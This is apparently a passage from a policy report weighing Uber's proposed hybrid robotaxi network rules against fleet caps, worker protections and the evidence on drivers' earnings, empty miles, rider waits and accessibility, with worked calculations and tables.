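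A hybrid-network rule would be a poor remedy for any of these faults. A Waymo booked through Uber runs the same software as one booked through Waymo's app, and would drive past the same closure sign. Regulators can deal with the faults directly, as California did when it took the cars off freeways but let them stay on city streets.

California also has a direct remedy for blocked emergency crews. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. From July 2028, companies will have to send a technician at once when a car blocks traffic or an emergency crew. Cities will be able to seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs first responders for more than 30 minutes. The law will apply whichever app the rider used.

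The freeway suspension supports Uber's argument about reliability. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that losing freeways is a serious problem for airport trips. A mixed platform can send a human driver who can take the freeway, which makes the service more convenient but doesn't make the robotaxis safer.

### Uber's position on safety

Uber is not known to have publicly disputed Waymo's crash figures. In its policy paper, Uber (2026) relies mainly on arguments such as access and drivers' jobs, though according to Axios it also asks companies to work with city planners on safety. Uber's reported objections to the DC bill were not about crashes either.

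As Waymo's partner, Uber complained about particular safety problems, including cars that passed school buses in Austin. But claiming that robotaxis are more dangerous than its drivers would be awkward for Uber while it sells rides in Waymo's cars and plans to add thousands more robotaxis.

Uber could answer the safety argument without disputing the crash figures. It could say that a hybrid-network rule would hardly reduce driverless miles. That is plausible for Uber's own platform but less plausible for a company like Waymo, which might stay out of the state. Or it could argue that protecting drivers' incomes and riders' access is worth some additional injuries. Uber has not published an estimate of how many driverless miles its New Jersey quota would prevent, so lawmakers there would have to make their own.

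## Drivers' jobs: what the unions want and what the evidence shows

Some of the strongest opposition to robotaxis in Washington came from part-time drivers. 32BJ SEIU, a service workers' union, has more than 20,000 members in the area who clean or guard buildings or work at airports. In a news release quoted in WTOP News' *Future of driverless vehicles, robotaxis to be debated by DC Council* (2026), the union says that over 40% work part-time and that many of them drive for Uber or Lyft to make ends meet.

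Crystal Middleton, a security officer, told the DC Council in July that she works a nine-hour shift and then drives for another five or six hours. Her employer had cut overtime, and driving pays for her groceries and phone bill, WTOP News reports. Helen Raynor, another guard, said she drives about 20 hours a week when her family of five needs the money (Velazquez, 2026). She pointed out that the apps rank drivers in tiers and offer rides first to those who drive consistently. If rides became scarce, occasional drivers like her could be the first to lose work.

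### What the unions asked for

32BJ mainly wanted the city to wait. Its executive vice president, Jaime Contreras, called robotaxis a "job killer" in July, but he told Reason that the union supports innovation when it "creates good union jobs". The November version of the DC bill partly addressed this. It would give ride-hailing drivers and contractors who maintain robotaxis a right to organize, but Contreras still thought the city was rushing. Bash quotes him as saying that robots would never come to the city if he had his way, but that the technology is here and workers need the right protections first.

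Teamsters Local 639 represents a different group of workers, UPS drivers, and the DC bill would have allowed driverless deliveries as well as rides. The local's president, Bill Davis, told Velazquez that a couple of thousand workers could lose hours or jobs, including the 1,500 UPS drivers in Washington. That seems high for a bill that would have started each company at 200 vehicles, especially since someone would still have to carry parcels from the van to the door. But a hybrid-network rule for ride-hailing would not help these drivers.

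In California, where Waymo already operates, the Teamsters asked the state in February to suspend the company's license indefinitely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s Teamsters call for Waymo ban* (2026). They also want a law requiring a human operator in every autonomous delivery vehicle at all times, a much stricter demand than Uber's.

The Machinists' union, whose members include tens of thousands of ride-hailing drivers, opposed the DC bill for its lack of "guardrails". According to the Star-Telegram, the union's political director, Hasan Solomon, argued in a letter that drivers spend their wages on local rent and groceries, while robotaxi fares would go to investors in Silicon Valley.

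Drivers in Atlanta have made the most specific requests. According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026), the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union asked the city council in August for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to pay for training and grants for displaced drivers. It also wants caps on robotaxis, more data from the companies and a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport, a dependable source of work for drivers. The union wants these protections even though its drivers already share Uber's app with Waymo's cars.

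Janeese Lewis George, the next mayor of Washington, has also made the jobs argument. In an October post quoted by the local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) in *JLG*, she wrote that the city faced "a jobs crisis" and that rushing to legalize robotaxis would be irresponsible. She voted against the bill the next month.

### Common ground with Uber

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Uber and unions had been working on the same side in some places, according to HRD's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*. Manny Pastreich, the president of 32BJ, told the newspaper that their combined pressure had helped delay the spread of robotaxis. Where Uber opposes robotaxis for its own strategic reasons, "we'll take it", he said, but he would not depend on Uber's support, Sheera reports.

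In Washington, Uber and the unions both opposed the May bill over jobs. But if the council had added Uber's proposed rule, Uber might have supported the bill and left the unions to oppose it alone.

The alliance is also limited to certain states. 32BJ officials noted that Uber does not defend human drivers in more than 20 states where robotaxis meet less resistance, including California, Nevada and Texas, according to *Uber ve taksi şirketleri Waymo'ya karşı savaş başlattı!* in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim. Uber could reply that it is easier to shape a new law than to reopen one that already lets robotaxis operate. Still, if drivers were Uber's main concern, it would presumably start in California, where Uber says robotaxis have already reduced drivers' earnings.

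Unions also have older reasons to distrust Uber. Uber repeatedly challenged Seattle's laws on collective bargaining for drivers, and it spent $59 million to overturn California rules that would have made many drivers employees with a right to the minimum wage. *Robotaxi Open Letter*, from the group Drivers Union, compares robotaxi companies to Uber and Lyft, which it accuses of attracting drivers with high pay and then cutting that pay once they had taken over the taxi business.

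Uber says it has changed. In his May letter, Andrew Macdonald cited dozens of agreements with labor groups and admitted that the company's concern for drivers "might feel ironic". The agreements are some evidence of change, but they don't show what will happen once Uber has enough robotaxis. Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* that Dara Khosrowshahi expects automation to take over most of the work within that period. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times that "drivers have to lose" for robotaxis to scale.

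### Where the figure of four drivers comes from

Javi Correoso, Uber's policy chief, told the DC Council that one driverless car displaces about four drivers. The figure comes from Uber's policy paper, where the only explanation is that most drivers work part-time and a robotaxi is online most of the day, so in California one robotaxi "does the work of about four drivers". Uber has published no calculation for the figure.

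The fleet and ride totals in The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* give a rough average of 125 rides a week for each Waymo car. At that rate, one robotaxi would match four drivers if each driver provided about 31 rides a week.

That is a believable number for a part-time driver. According to Uber, 61% of drivers and couriers use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week, and another 24% use it for fewer than 40. If the first group averages 10 hours, the second 30 and the rest 45, the overall average is about 20 hours. At an assumed 1.5 rides an hour, the average driver would provide about 30 rides a week.

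The calculation so far treats every robotaxi ride as one that a driver would otherwise have provided. Some riders would instead have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves. Let R be the robotaxi's rides per week, r a driver's rides per week, and n the share of robotaxi rides that are new to ride-hailing:

Drivers' work replaced by one robotaxi = R × (1 − n) ÷ r

With R at 125 and 1.5 rides an hour, the result depends heavily on the kind of driver and the share of new rides:

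| Driver's week | No new rides | A quarter new | Half new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (15 rides) | 8.3 drivers | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 20 hours (30 rides) | 4.2 drivers | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 40 hours (60 rides) | 2.1 drivers | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Uber's figure is therefore reasonable if the drivers are part-time and robotaxis attract almost no new riders. In each row of the first column, the robotaxi takes over the same 83 hours of work a week, or about two full-time jobs.

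"Does the work of" is also more careful than "displaces", because four people could stop driving or 40 could each lose a tenth of their rides. The second outcome may be more likely at first, and would appear in the data as lower earnings for many drivers rather than lost jobs.

Uber has told investors that robotaxis bring new riders. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026) quotes its statement that robotaxis had "grown the category overall" in San Francisco, where Waymo competes through its own app. If so, Waymo must have displaced fewer drivers there than one would estimate from its ride count alone. Uber gave the council the figure for work replaced but no estimate of that growth.

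The unions say in a news release that Waymo took nearly 30% of San Francisco's ride-hailing market in 20 months. That would leave human drivers with about 70%, so the whole market would have had to grow by about 43% for them to keep as many rides as before. If it had grown by 20%, they would have had 16% fewer rides.

### The same ratio in Washington

If each robotaxi does the work of four drivers, one company's initial fleet of 200 in DC would do the work of 800 drivers. The 800 cars allowed citywide under the November bill would do the work of 3,200. Fischer and Reinstein put the number of gig workers in the District at about 35,000, so these figures equal about 2% and 9% of that workforce. If a quarter of the robotaxis' rides were new rather than taken from drivers, the figures would fall to 600 and 2,400 drivers.

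The 35,000 probably include people who deliver food or do other gig work, so the share of ride-hailing drivers affected would be higher. Drivers in the busy center would also lose more than those on the outskirts. But with a limit of 800 cars, robotaxis would not have come close to eliminating the occupation in Washington.

Robotaxis also create some work. At the July council hearing, Waymo's Matthew Walsh acknowledged job losses but expected growth in areas such as fleet management and vehicle parts. "We go through an incredible amount of tires," he said, according to Axios. In Nashville, where Lyft offers Waymo rides, human drivers are starting to clean, maintain and reposition the cars, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026).

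These jobs are unlikely to make up for the ones that disappear. The Daily Upside cites a George Washington University study that found the transition could cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. Depot shifts would also be a poor substitute for driving for people like Middleton, who already has a full-time job and needs to choose her extra hours.

The timing is also uncertain. Gridwise, a company that analyzes gig workers' trips and pay, cites S&P Global's estimate that robotaxis may not overtake human ride-hailing nationally until about 2041. A study involving Tunay Tunca of the University of Maryland also suggests that drivers have little to fear soon, according to WTOP News' *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026). But drivers could be affected sooner in cities where robotaxis arrive early, and Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold by the end of 2027.

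### Pay and trips where robotaxis operate

The best American data come from Gridwise (2026), which in January compared drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with drivers nationwide, using records from 2024 and 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers in these five robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, while the national drop was 2.6%. In Los Angeles the drop was nearly 10%.

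Velazquez reports the Los Angeles figure as a fall in the number of Uber and Lyft trips, but Gridwise measured trips per hour. If more people start driving, trips per hour can fall even when riders take just as many trips.

Hourly pay, before tips and expenses, rose about 1.8% nationwide but fell in three of the five cities. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* gives the city figures. Gridwise's later analysis, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, tracks the platforms' fee rate (the share of the fare that Uber or Lyft keeps) up to the second quarter of 2026.

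| Place | Drivers' hourly pay, late 2024 to late 2025 | Platform fee rate, spring 2024 to spring 2026 | How riders book a Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −3.7% | −3.3% | Waymo's app |
| San Francisco | −1.7% | −46.3% | Waymo's app |
| Phoenix | −0.4% | −12.9% | Waymo's app, and Uber until spring 2026 |
| Austin | No decline | −18.4% | Uber |
| Atlanta | No decline | −28.7% | Uber |
| Nationwide | +1.8% | +6.9% | |

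The pay figures support part of what Uber says. Hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles but not in Austin and Atlanta. But the figures cover only five cities, which differ in much more than who runs the app. Waymo had far more cars in San Francisco than in Austin or Atlanta, so San Francisco drivers might have lost more work under any arrangement.

Khosrowshahi told Fast Company in June that Uber is also recruiting fewer drivers in Austin and Atlanta, partly to protect drivers' earnings. Axios reports that he has said drivers in those cities are "making more money". Fewer recruits means more rides for each existing driver, whether or not robotaxis share the app. The earnings figures leave out people who would have started driving but now can't.

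Contrary to Khosrowshahi's account, the Atlanta drivers' union reports lower pay and longer waits since Waymo arrived, but it relies on anecdotes and screenshots that members share in a WhatsApp group. Liza Ramsey, speaking for the union, said higher gas, insurance and maintenance costs could also contribute. Neither she nor Khosrowshahi has published data that would show who is right.

The newer figures complicate Uber's case. In San Francisco, the platforms' typical fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip between spring 2024 and spring 2026, while the typical rider still paid $16.95. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter. One plausible explanation is that competition from Waymo's app pushed Uber and Lyft to charge smaller fees, which left more for drivers.

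That would be good for those drivers, but quarterly earnings can also rise because drivers work more hours or because low earners quit. Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers in Los Angeles, where the platforms barely lowered their fee rate, have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. They may have chosen to work less or given up waiting for rides.

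Industry-wide trends make the comparison even harder. Gridwise's annual report, published in March 2026, found that 60% of consumers had cut back on ride-hailing because of prices. The share of drivers' time spent on trips fell 3.6% in robotaxi cities and 3.0% nationwide. Local tourism and population changes could explain a gap that small.

The largest reported fall in drivers' income comes from China. A study by Chinese and American researchers, described in the Irish Times, used more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers in Wuhan in 2024. Average daily income fell by 11% after robotaxis arrived. The drivers also worked longer hours, so their hourly income must have fallen by more. Many became unhappy and started looking for other jobs. The result shows that a large effect is possible, but the effect in New Jersey could be a different size. Wuhan is one of the world's largest testing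 grounds for driverless cars, and its taxi drivers may have fewer ways to adjust than an American who drives for Uber at weekends.

### What the quota would guarantee

The 85% quota in Uber's New Jersey draft would not set how many drivers share the human-driven rides or how much they earn. Suppose a platform provides 100,000 rides a week, 85,000 of them with human drivers. If 2,800 people drive, each gets about 30 rides. If the platform signs up another 2,800, it still meets the quota, but each driver gets about 15.

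The platform would also decide which rides went to human drivers. If robotaxis took 15 airport trips at $40 each and drivers took 85 short trips at $12, the drivers would have 85% of the rides but only 63% of the fares. UCLA researchers studied this risk on mixed platforms and found that, if robotaxis get the good fares, drivers may quit faster than new robotaxis can replace them, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Uber would have a reason to avoid that, since it would lose riders too, but the rule's reported wording would not require it to give drivers a share of the good trips.

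The quota would protect New Jersey drivers mostly by keeping Waymo's own app out, because Uber would be unlikely to reach the 15% limit soon. Three years without Waymo may be worth having for a union that wants time. But if competition from Waymo did lower the platforms' fees in San Francisco, New Jersey drivers would miss out on that benefit. The protection would also end all at once after three years, when robotaxis might be cheaper and far more numerous.

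A fleet cap limits the loss of work more directly. With 800 cars, each replacing at most 83 hours of driving a week, Washington's drivers would lose no more than about 66,000 hours a week in total. That limit would hold regardless of which app the cars used or how few people took ride-hailing trips. It would rise only if each car became busier or the council raised the cap. The cap would not stop Uber from cutting drivers' pay.

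Retraining money helps people after they have lost work, and the sums in DC were small. For a company with 200 cars that each drove 120 miles a day, the mileage tax and permit fees in the May bill would have provided at most about $1.7 million a year for training, or roughly $2,070 for each of the 800 drivers whose work the cars would do. The November version would have provided about $220 per driver. Both figures are before the city deducted the cost of running the program.

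Atlanta's proposed fee would raise about $810 to $1,630 a year per driver, assuming the same ratio of four drivers to one robotaxi. Waymo has offered a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. The ratio implies 16,000 drivers for Waymo's present fleet, so an equal split would give each driver a one-time payment of $1,250.

Training would also not help some of the people who testified. Demani Petron-King, who has worked at UPS for almost 20 years, told Velazquez he would not know where to begin looking for a job. The DC fund was for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, so he could not have used it. Raynor could have used it, but she needs a way to earn extra money when the family budget runs short, which a course in a new trade would not provide.

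Of these measures, only bargaining rights could directly raise pay. A union could negotiate the platform's fee, a minimum rate per trip or a fair division of airport rides. It could not make riders choose a human driver, and it would have less bargaining power as robotaxis became able to replace striking members.

| Measure | What it would secure | What drivers could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| 85% quota | Most of each platform's rides for three years | Pay per ride, the best fares, rides per person |
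| Fleet cap | A ceiling on the work robotaxis can take | Pay per ride |
| Retraining fund | Some help after the loss of work | The work itself, and its flexible hours |
| Bargaining rights | A say in pay and conditions | Rides, as robotaxis get cheaper |

Combining the quota with bargaining rights would give drivers much more power than either would alone. The quota ties robotaxi rides to human-driven ones, so a strike would reduce the number of robotaxi rides the platform could legally sell, at least if the state measured the share over short periods. Uber proposed the quota in New Jersey, but it is not known to have proposed bargaining rights alongside it.

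### Data that would settle the question

For each neighborhood, researchers would need the number of active drivers, their hours online, their hours with a passenger and their pay after expenses, before and after robotaxis arrived. Uber and Lyft already hold most of these records, and Waymo would have to add its own trips by area and date. Robotaxi service areas have well-defined boundaries and expand in stages, so researchers could compare drivers just inside a new boundary with drivers just outside it. That would rule out most citywide causes, such as a poor tourist season, although drivers who moved across the boundary would make the result less clear.

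Researchers would also have to ask robotaxi riders how they would otherwise have traveled. The answers would replace the guesses about new rides in the four-drivers calculation. Researchers would also need to count the drivers who quit and the people Uber would have recruited without robotaxis, because the remaining drivers' average earnings can rise while total income from driving falls.

Austin and Atlanta will offer a better test of the hybrid network itself if Waymo opens its own app there in January 2028 as planned. If competition from a separate app harms drivers more than robotaxis on Uber do, drivers' earnings in those two cities should then fall compared with similar places. A fair test would require Uber to keep its recruiting steady and publish the results, and researchers to account for any other robotaxis that joined Uber's platform at the same time.

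## Whether mixed networks serve riders and streets better

Uber says that, compared with a robotaxi-only service, a mixed network handles busy hours better, needs fewer cars, drives fewer empty miles and reaches more people. Some of these claims could be true and others false. The claim about busy hours is the easiest to check because it is mostly arithmetic.

### A day's demand in numbers

Suppose riders in a small city request 100 rides an hour for 20 hours of the day and 300 an hour for the other four, or 3,200 rides in all. Each car can provide two rides an hour.

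A robotaxi-only service would need 150 cars to meet the peak. Those cars could provide 7,200 rides a day, but riders would take only 3,200, or 44% of capacity. A mixed network could keep 50 robotaxis busy around the clock and bring in 100 human drivers for the four peak hours. The robotaxis would provide 2,400 of the rides and the drivers would provide the other 800, or 25%.

The example flatters the mixed network slightly, since its robotaxis never stop to charge, while a larger fleet could charge during the quiet hours. It also leaves out costs, which decide whether mixing is worthwhile. Let R be the rides an extra robotaxi would provide in a day, h the cost of a ride with a human driver, r the cost of running a robotaxi for one ride, and F the daily cost of owning the robotaxi. Buying it saves money if:

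R × (h − r) > F

A robotaxi that works only at the peak provides eight rides a day. If a human ride costs $10 and a robotaxi ride $3, the extra car saves $56 a day before the cost of owning it. If owning it costs $60 a day, human drivers can serve the peak more cheaply. If it costs $50, robotaxis are cheaper even at the peak, and the most efficient network has no human drivers.

| Network | Robotaxis | Human share of rides | Cost per ride if a robotaxi costs $60 a day | Cost per ride at $50 a day |
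|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis only | 150 | 0% | $5.81 | $5.34 |
| Mixed, with robotaxis always busy | 50 | 25% | $5.69 | $5.53 |
| Mixed, under an 85% human-driver quota | 10 | 85% | $9.14 | $9.11 |

New Jersey's draft quota would limit this network to 10 robotaxis. Human drivers would have to provide 80 of the 100 rides in every quiet hour, when they have no advantage over a robotaxi. That would make the average cost of a ride about $3.45 higher than with the 25% mix at $60 a day.

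If the network bought only as many robotaxis as it could keep busy all day, busy hours alone would justify an 85% human share only if the four peak hours had 35 times as many rides per hour as the rest of the day, rather than the three times in the example. Real demand varies more than in the example. AllMind AI's *Why Uber's Hybrid Network Could Win the Robotaxi Race* summarizes Uber's figures, in which a typical Monday in Austin reaches about 45% of Saturday's peak and the quietest times of day can fall to about 5% of the peak. But a fleet sized for the quietest hour would be too small for most of the day, so even these swings don't imply an 85% human share.

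A high share of human drivers can be efficient for other reasons. Robotaxis may be scarce, too expensive or unable to make most trips, which is why well over 99% of Uber's trips still have a human driver. In that case, companies will use mostly human drivers without a law requiring it. The efficient share will change as robotaxis get cheaper, so a fixed percentage would stop matching it.

### What models of mixed fleets predict

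Researchers have studied the same trade-off with more realistic assumptions. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026) distinguishes committed capacity, meaning robotaxis that someone has already paid for, from flexible capacity, meaning drivers who turn up when the pay is good enough. *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (2019) assumes steady demand. Even without peaks, the most profitable fleet can be all human, all robotaxi or a mixture, depending on what a robotaxi costs relative to a driver.

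*Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) offers the best academic support for Uber. It models a market with a fixed fleet of robotaxis, a flexible pool of drivers and uncertain demand. Dispatch gets more efficient as a platform grows, because a larger platform is more likely to have a car near each rider. The paper compares a shared platform with separate ones, and a single robotaxi supplier with several.

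Cheaper robotaxis don't always lower fares in this model. When robotaxis have their own platform, they draw riders away from the drivers' platform. Some drivers quit, the rest are farther from each rider, and the human-driven service gets worse. With only one robotaxi supplier and drivers who are quick to quit, fares can end up higher than they were before robotaxis arrived. Only a shared platform lowers fares under every combination of assumptions that Lian and van Ryzin tried.

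A guarantee of lower fares is a demanding test, though. Separate platforms can also lower fares in many of the cases, and competition among robotaxi suppliers lowers them under either arrangement. San Francisco, where Waymo has its own app and a large share of the market, looks most like the case in which fares are predicted to rise. Yet by Gridwise's figures, the typical Uber or Lyft fare there was the same in spring 2026 as two years earlier. A longer period or a larger Waymo fleet might still produce a rise.

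Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Shared Roadways, Platforms & Benefits*, rely heavily on this model in recommending hybrid networks. They wrote for the Eno Center for Transportation with a grant from Lyft, though Eno kept editorial control. In their conclusion they call Lian and van Ryzin's work "empirical research", but it is a mathematical model and doesn't measure what happened in any city.

Mixed platforms may also have to leave robotaxis idle to keep their human drivers, a problem robotaxi-only services don't have. Drivers leave if they get too few rides, so a platform that needs them on Saturday night may have to give them rides on Tuesday afternoon, even when robotaxis are free. *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms* finds this risk in every arrangement that includes human drivers. The losses can be very large if the robotaxi supplier and the platform are separate companies,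 because the supplier will provide fewer cars when it expects the platform to underuse them.

The remedy in that model is a contract that commits the platform to using the robotaxis a certain amount. With that commitment, a shared platform is more efficient than a robotaxi-only one. This result supports Uber's business model, but the quota in its New Jersey draft could stop a platform from keeping the commitment. Once robotaxis reached 15% of rides, the platform would have to leave them idle, even if it had promised the supplier more use.

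Platforms may not always need human drivers to add cars when demand rises. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) models a platform that owns some robotaxis and rents privately owned self-driving cars when it needs more. With 500 cars of its own, the platform rents others only at peak hours, and with more than 900 it rents hardly any. Private cars that can work as robotaxis are not yet on sale. If they become common, their owners could offer them on busy evenings as drivers do now, which would greatly weaken the argument for keeping human drivers to cover busy hours.

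### Empty miles

California has the best data on how far robotaxis drive without passengers, because its utilities commission makes operators report their mileage. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* analyzed 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025. It counted a mile as empty if the car was waiting for a request, repositioning or driving to a pickup.

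By that definition, about 46% of Waymo's miles were empty. The share was 64% in the first month but fell as the service grew, and it has stayed between 43% and 45% since mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. By the end of 2025, cars waited about 18 minutes between trips, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period.

Most of the clear progress came from shorter drives to pickups, since a larger fleet is more likely to have a car nearby. Miles spent waiting and repositioning, which worry cities most because no rider has requested the car, showed no consistent trend.

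Human drivers may do no better than robotaxis at avoiding empty miles. Abdelhalim cites a 2019 study that put the empty share for conventional ride-hailing at over 40%, also counting every mile without a paying passenger as empty. Truslow and Higgins give a wider range, from 20% to more than 40%. Streetsblog California (2026) therefore slightly overstates the evidence when it reports that both kinds of service drive almost half their miles empty, which is true of Waymo but near the top of the range for human drivers.

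Some of that range may come from what researchers count. A driver who lives 20 miles from downtown drives there before the first ride and back after the last, and a study that starts counting when the driver opens the app will miss some of that driving. A robotaxi makes similar trips to and from its depot, so a fair comparison would have to include both kinds of trip.

All of Waymo's California miles came from its own app, so they can't show whether a mixed network would have fewer empty miles. Nobody appears to have published the same breakdown for Austin or Atlanta. In the example above, the mixed network would have no spare robotaxis, while the robotaxi-only service would have 100 for 20 hours a day. They would add no traffic if they parked, but if each drove five miles for every hour it waited, they would add 10,000 empty miles a day.

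The outcome therefore depends on parking and road charges at least as much as on the type of network. The 100 drivers who came in for the peak would also drive empty between rides and to and from the busy areas. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* finds that larger platform-owned fleets have many more empty vehicle hours and serve hardly any more riders, but an empty car is much less of a problem for a city in a parking lot than on a crowded street.

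### Waits, fares and trips per car

Riders in San Francisco usually wait longer for a Waymo than for an Uber and pay more. Obi (2026), an app that compares ride-hailing prices, studied Bay Area rides in late 2025. According to Particle News, Obi simulated 94,348 requests, and the average wait was 5.74 minutes for Waymo, 5.14 for Lyft and 3.15 for Uber. Waymo charged 12.7% more than Uber and 27.3% more than Lyft.

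Truslow and Higgins cite February 2026 research by the investment bank Jefferies on Austin, where riders order Waymos through Uber. The research found that riders waited about 30% longer for a Waymo than for one of Uber's human drivers, and that the trip took about 45% longer. Waymo fares were similar or slightly higher.

| | San Francisco, Waymo's app | Austin, Uber's app |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a Waymo, compared with a human driver on Uber | 82% longer | About 30% longer |
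| Waymo's fare, compared with Uber's | 12.7% higher | Similar or slightly higher |
| Waymo rides per car per day, mid-2025 | About 18 | About 36 |

The comparison favors Austin's mixed network on every measure, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because Obi and Jefferies used different methods. The 82% longer wait in San Francisco amounts to only two and a half extra minutes, and without the actual waits in Austin, nobody can tell which city's Waymo riders waited less. Fares for robotaxis and human-driven cars are close in Austin because Uber charges the same for both, which doesn't show whether those fares are low.

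The figures for rides per car, based on totals that Truslow and Higgins collected, also need some care because they divide rides in June 2025 by fleets counted at other times, about 100 cars in Austin and 800 in San Francisco. If the San Francisco fleet grew between June and the August count, its cars were busier than the table suggests. Austin's cars also provided only 4% of the ride-hailing trips in their area, compared with about 20% for Waymo in San Francisco, so Uber could choose the most convenient of many requests for them.

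Los Angeles tests that explanation. Waymo's share there was only 2.4%, yet its cars completed just 17 rides a day each through its own app. In Phoenix, where nearly all of the 400 cars were also on Waymo's app, they completed 23. Austin is still well ahead of both. Uber makes a similar claim about its own marketplace. AllMind AI reports that, by Uber's count, robotaxis there complete about 30% more trips per day and have estimated pickup times about 25% shorter. Uber's figure is smaller than the gap in the table and more believable, but outsiders need data to check it too.

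Waymo's app is nevertheless fairly reliable without human drivers as backup. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of the 3.9 million trips that Californians requested in the last quarter of 2025. The rate barely changed during the year, even though requests rose 40% in that quarter alone. The rate leaves out people who saw a long wait or a high fare and never requested a trip.

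Waymo copes with busy hours partly by raising fares. Truslow and Higgins report that its fares in San Francisco rise more at rush hour than Uber's or Lyft's, and that it is cheaper than both early in the morning. They attribute the increases to profit, but higher fares also ration a fixed number of cars. They can't put more Waymos on the road, but they lead some riders to give up or choose another app. Either way, Uber is right that a robotaxi-only service is least convenient at the peak.

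### Which neighborhoods get service

Waymo's service areas don't suggest that either arrangement reaches more places. Its Atlanta service covered 65 square miles when it began on Uber, according to Quartz. In Phoenix, where Waymo has long had its own app, the service covers about 315 square miles, according to Electrek. That difference probably has more to do with the age of the service than with the app. In the spring of 2026, Waymo announced expansions in Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area together, bringing its total to more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities.

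A company has to map and test an area before its robotaxis can work there, whichever app sells the rides. Outlying areas are less profitable because cars drive farther between passengers. Uber's human drivers can fill those gaps, as the company says, but they can do so whether Waymo's cars are on Uber's app, as in Austin, or not, as in the Bay Area. A rider in Oakland can't get a Waymo on any app but can get a human driver on Uber's. A mixed platform's advantage here is that riders don't have to check two apps.

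A mixed platform may make service on the outskirts worse. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation of New York City by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin. They used 1.1 million real midday trips from January 2020 to model a platform that adds robotaxis to a fleet of human drivers. In the simulation, the platform sent its robotaxis to the busiest areas, and as drivers quit, other parts of the city ran short of cars.

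With 13,000 human drivers and no robotaxis, 93% of the people who requested a ride got one. After the platform replaced all its drivers with 9,000 robotaxis, only 84% did. Service fell about 5% in Times Square and 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. The average wait rose by about a minute in Times Square and by 20 minutes in some outlying areas.

Part of that decline must come from having fewer cars, and the simulation covers only two midday hours. It also models how one profit-seeking platform might behave, and Uber could avoid that behavior by dispatching its cars differently. But the simulation shows that the "two-tier" service Uber warns about can arise on a platform like Uber's own. A shared-platform rule wouldn't prevent it, and neither would a statewide ride quota, because the platform could meet the quota entirely with downtown rides.

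Age limits also affect who gets service. Uber and Lyft offer accounts for teenagers. In June 2026, Truslow and Higgins wrote that Waymo accepted only adults everywhere but Phoenix. Waymo could change that policy without changing its network.

### Riders with disabilities

Human drivers help some disabled riders and turn others away. Uber points out that someone with a folding wheelchair or limited use of their hands may need a driver's help to get in. Claire Stanley, an advocacy director at the American Council of the Blind, says in NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* that some drivers pull up, see her guide dog and tell her they don't want her in their car. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse the dog, and she values the freedom of riding in one.

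The law bars drivers from discriminating against disabled riders, but complaining afterward wouldn't get Stanley to her appointment. Like the autistic riders Conner Cummings described to the council, she would benefit from a mixed network only if she could insist on a robotaxi.

Riders who stay in their wheelchairs need a vehicle with a ramp and a way to secure the chair. Kelly Mack, who uses such vehicles in Washington, told NOTUS that most of the accessible rides she orders from Uber and Lyft are canceled. Taxis complete about 96% of the city's wheelchair-accessible rides, more than 166,000 in 2025. Uber, Lyft and all other providers complete the remaining rides, roughly 7,000.

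Having human drivers on an app doesn't by itself provide wheelchair access. Washington requires taxi companies to make 20% of their fleets accessible, but set no such requirement when it legalized Uber and Lyft. Jonathan Rogers, who runs the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles, calls that a "big flaw" and wants the council to avoid repeating it with robotaxis.

Waymo has no wheelchair-accessible robotaxis. In some cities it works with local organizations that provide accessible vehicles with human drivers, and it told NOTUS it was considering how to do something similar in Washington. Tesla told the council it is trying to develop an accessible robotaxi. An accessible vehicle might not be enough, because wheelchair users currently cannot secure themselves in a vehicle without help, as Truslow and Higgins note.

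For now, wheelchair users will need trained human drivers in suitable vehicles. Waymo's arrangements suggest that a company can provide some of these rides without joining Uber's platform. Neither of Uber's proposals is known to have required any accessible vehicles.

### Whether the benefits need a mandate

Companies already combine robotaxis and human drivers voluntarily. In Nashville, Waymo sells rides through its own app and also through Lyft's, according to InsideEVs.

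Even Truslow and Higgins, who think hybrid networks should be permanent, do not ask for a law requiring them. They wrote that DC's bill could offer incentives for shared networks and support for drivers who keep working.

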